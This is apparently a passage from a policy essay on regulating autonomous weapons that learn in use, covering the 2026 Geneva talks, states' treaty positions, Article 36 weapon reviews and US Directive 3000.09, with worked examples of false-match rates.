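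The military argument for letting weapons adapt is that an enemy will try to make them fail. A weapon that needs permission for every change cannot adapt once it loses communications. Turkey argued that weapons must be able to defend themselves, navigate safely and complete their missions when an opponent jams communications or launches a cyberattack.

This argument is sound for navigation, where adaptation can even help a weapon stay within its limits. Suppose jamming blocks a drone's satellite positioning, so the drone estimates its position from its speed and heading, with an error of 2% of the distance flown. At 40 metres per second, it flies 24 kilometres in ten minutes and may then be 480 metres from its estimated position. If its approved area is a square with two-kilometre sides, and the error is parallel to one side, nearly a quarter of the area it searches lies outside the square.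 A drone that corrects its estimate by comparing camera images with a map can stay inside.

Deception is a harder case. An opponent can put out inflatable tanks, or cover real ones with nets and branches so that they no longer match the target profile. A weapon with a frozen model may strike the decoys and fail to recognize the real tanks. If it could relax its profile in flight, it would find more of the tanks, but it would also match more civilian trucks covered with tarpaulins.

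If a weapon learned during a mission, nobody would be there to tell it which of its matches were correct, so it could reinforce its own mistakes, the risk that Goodman and colleagues described. An opponent who worked out how the weapon learned could also deliberately show it misleading examples. Engineers who retrain the model between missions can at least check the new examples and test the result before anyone uses it.

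The best reply to the military argument is to let a weapon narrow an attack on its own but require a person to widen it. A weapon that has lost contact with its operator could still shrink the area of the attack, require a closer match to the target profile, or abort the attack. Only a person could enlarge the area, extend the time, add a type of target, or accept a looser match. Widening an attack would be most dangerous when communications are jammed, because nobody could then notice a mistake and recall the weapon.

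This rule could let an opponent with a good jammer make some attacks fail. Commanders can reduce that risk where few civilians are present by approving wider limits before launch. At sea, with one civilian vessel per 100 km² and the same false-match rate of 0.5%, a search of 400 km² gives an expected 0.02 false matches, a fiftieth of the figure for the town over an area a hundred times as large. In a town, failing to destroy a vehicle is usually better than letting a weapon that nobody can contact search more streets.

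Aborting an attack also has to be safe, as with the fallback controllers described earlier. India pointed out that a weapon can't always be deactivated in time, and proposed that the text also allow redirecting it. A missile that shuts down over a town still falls on the town, so its designers would need to provide a safer place for it to go.

### The loss of predictability and reliability

The draft that the experts considered in the summer of 2026 required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The September 3 version dropped only explainability, as Chile and Stop Killer Robots noted in that afternoon's session, according to the United Nations transcript. The adopted report contains none of these four requirements. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists them among the provisions removed because certain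 states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes. References to ethical considerations and to design and development were also removed.

In the United Nations transcript for the morning of September 2, Pakistan made the clearest case for keeping requirements that autonomous weapons be predictable, consistent, and explainable. People can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behavior is predictable, and they can rely on that judgment only if the weapon then consistently behaves as predicted. After an attack, investigators can establish who was responsible only if they can reconstruct and explain what the weapon did.

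Russia had objected earlier in the same session that it was unclear what the terms meant or how anyone would apply them, though it offered to work on definitions. The objection was reasonable, but a speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions the next day, defining reliability, for example, as the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the anticipated effects. Australia suggested the qualifier "adequately", which would have avoided requiring perfection.

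The false-match example shows why these terms matter for a learning weapon. If tests establish a false-match rate between 0.4% and 0.6%, the commander can expect between 0.8 and 1.2 false matches. If the weapon has changed since the tests and its rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2%, the expected number is between 0.2 and 4, a range too wide for the commander to make a serious judgment about civilian harm.

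Some protection remains, since humanitarian law still prohibits indiscriminate attacks regardless of what the report omits. The chair, presenting the report later in September in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also said that it requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. But whether people can understand a weapon is much harder to test than its probability of functioning correctly, and a developer could explain how a weapon learns without knowing what it will have learned by next week.

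### Who wants a treaty

The report is not binding. People disagree about what should follow it, partly over whether existing law is enough and partly over who decides how to apply it.

The Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It believes people must control a weapon's effects, but doesn't claim that the law requires a person to steer the weapon constantly. It considers measures such as limits on area and duration the minimum needed for that control. These measures don't specify a number of square kilometres or minutes, so states would keep a lot of freedom even if the measures were compulsory.

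Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban weapons that target people and weapons that people can't meaningfully control. It fears that states will pick and choose among the report's measures. Human Rights Watch urged the experts to keep "assurances that only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters". This wording is stricter than a rule that covers only material changes.

The United States argues that human judgment and control help states to comply with the law but aren't legal standards themselves. It would have preferred a longer list of measures that each state could choose from. It also doubted that the clause on parameters would always be necessary for a lawful attack. That doubt may be right for a weapon used against ships in an empty stretch of sea. In a town, though, the clause does seem necessary, because a weapon that can quadruple its own area of operation makes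 the commander's judgment about civilian harm worthless.

Russia sees no convincing reason for new restrictions or prohibitions. It accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control, and it argues that autonomous weapons can reduce harm to civilians. A more accurate weapon could do that, but it depends on how the weapon performs where it is used, and Russia opposed the provisions on predictability that would have helped to establish this performance. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Russia and the United States both favour national guidelines over binding international rules.

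Most states want a treaty. By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiating an instrument. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument but couldn't get consensus.

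The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva early on November 21, gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

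This is formal progress, since the earlier mandate was only to formulate elements. But the consensus rule hasn't changed, so the states that objected in November can object again in 2028. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers want states to be ready to consider a process outside the convention. A treaty negotiated that way could be stricter, because its supporters wouldn't need the consent of Russia or the United States. But those two countries would probably not join, so it wouldn't cover many of the weapons it was meant to limit.

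### When learning makes a weapon new

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The state conducts this review itself and doesn't have to publish the result.

Some important military powers, including the United States, have not joined the protocol. Ukraine's delegate said that this matters less than it seems because some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some members have none (United Nations transcript, afternoon of September 2). In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026) stressed that these reviews are a legal obligation for the protocol's members. The draft at that time said only that states "should" conduct them.

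Article 36 doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes new. The December draft called for a review of any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Britain preferred "material impact", a term it said was more familiar to the lawyers who do these reviews. Russia wanted to delete the provision, saying the idea of a legal review already covered it. Pakistan answered that reviewing modifications matters more for autonomous weapons than for any earlier kind.

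Pakistan's view is more convincing. A rifle stays much the same between reviews unless somebody rebuilds it, but a weapon that learns can change without anyone deciding to change it. If a state can choose whether to treat the changed weapon as new, the state may never review it again.

A practical rule is to require a new review when a change affects a fact that the reviewers relied on. Suppose they approved the weapon in the example for use against armoured vehicles, on the evidence that it wrongly identified no more than 0.5% of civilian vehicles as targets. A better estimate of the drone's position in flight would not affect that evidence. Neither would a change in its steering, if the reviewers examined the whole range within which the steering could adapt. Adding trucks to the list of targets, however, would require a new review.

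Retraining the weapon to recognise the same armoured vehicles under camouflage is a less clear case, because the purpose is the same but the false-match rate may not be. Engineers can compare the rates by testing the weapon on 1,000 civilian vehicles before and after retraining. A rise from 0.5% to 2% would be easy to see, because the number of false matches would go from about five to about twenty. The test vehicles would have to resemble those found where commanders intend to use the weapon, since a good result in a desert is weak evidence of how it would perform in a market town.

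A weapon that retrains itself during a mission can't run this test, because it has no set of vehicles that people have already labelled as civilian. Reviewers would have to approve every version its recognition network could become, as with a car that learns on the road, and this isn't feasible at present for a whole network. The simplest lawful arrangement is therefore to freeze the recognition model during each mission and review material changes between missions.

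The boundary of an autonomous weapon is harder to draw when weapons and sensors are networked. The adopted report describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and other components "operating together" that can find, choose and attack a target, with lethal results, without a human operator stepping in. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari points out that the sensors supplying target information may change from moment to moment, so it may not be possible to say in advance which combination forms the weapon. Sensors that aren't weapons themselves might then need an Article 36 review.

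Giving every camera on a battlefield its own legal review could become unmanageable, but ignoring the sensors would miss changes that affect what a weapon hits. If an army updates the software of a surveillance drone so that it labels more vehicles as military, a missile that relies on those labels will hit more civilian vehicles, even though the missile itself hasn't changed. Reviewing the information that passes between the parts, including how often it is wrong, would be more manageable than reviewing each part as a weapon.

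### US rules for changed weapons

The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area they intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator before it continues.

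In the example, this means a weapon that has found nothing in its 4 km² may not continue into the next district. If jamming has cut the link to its operator, it has to stop. US government policy is therefore close to the reply given above to the jamming argument, although US diplomats resisted making similar measures compulsory for everyone.

The directive also requires new verification and testing for any change made after a weapon has passed its initial operational tests. Engineers run regression tests to check that the change hasn't weakened critical safety features and to identify any new operating states. Testers then examine each new or revised state.

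Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use in the field. A modified version of an approved weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. A revision ordered in June 2026 may change any of these requirements.

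These rules suit software releases because engineers can test each release before soldiers receive it. They don't explicitly ban learning in flight, but a weapon that entered a new operating state over a town would be operating in a state nobody had tested. Developers would therefore have to show beforehand that every state the weapon could reach was acceptable. The word "substantially" also raises the question India asked in Geneva, which the department answers for its own weapons.

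Testing before release isn't enough, because opponents change their camouflage and civilians change their vehicles. An armed force also needs to check whether the false-match rate is rising in use. This is harder than monitoring a fleet of cars, because a strike can destroy much of the evidence and investigators may not be able to reach the site. Recording only the strikes would also miss most of the useful data. If the weapon recorded every vehicle it examined, people could label a sample of 1,000 civilian ones after the mission and repeat the comparison of five false matches with twenty. If the rate had risen, they could withdraw the weapon from towns before its next mission, without waiting for reports of civilian deaths.
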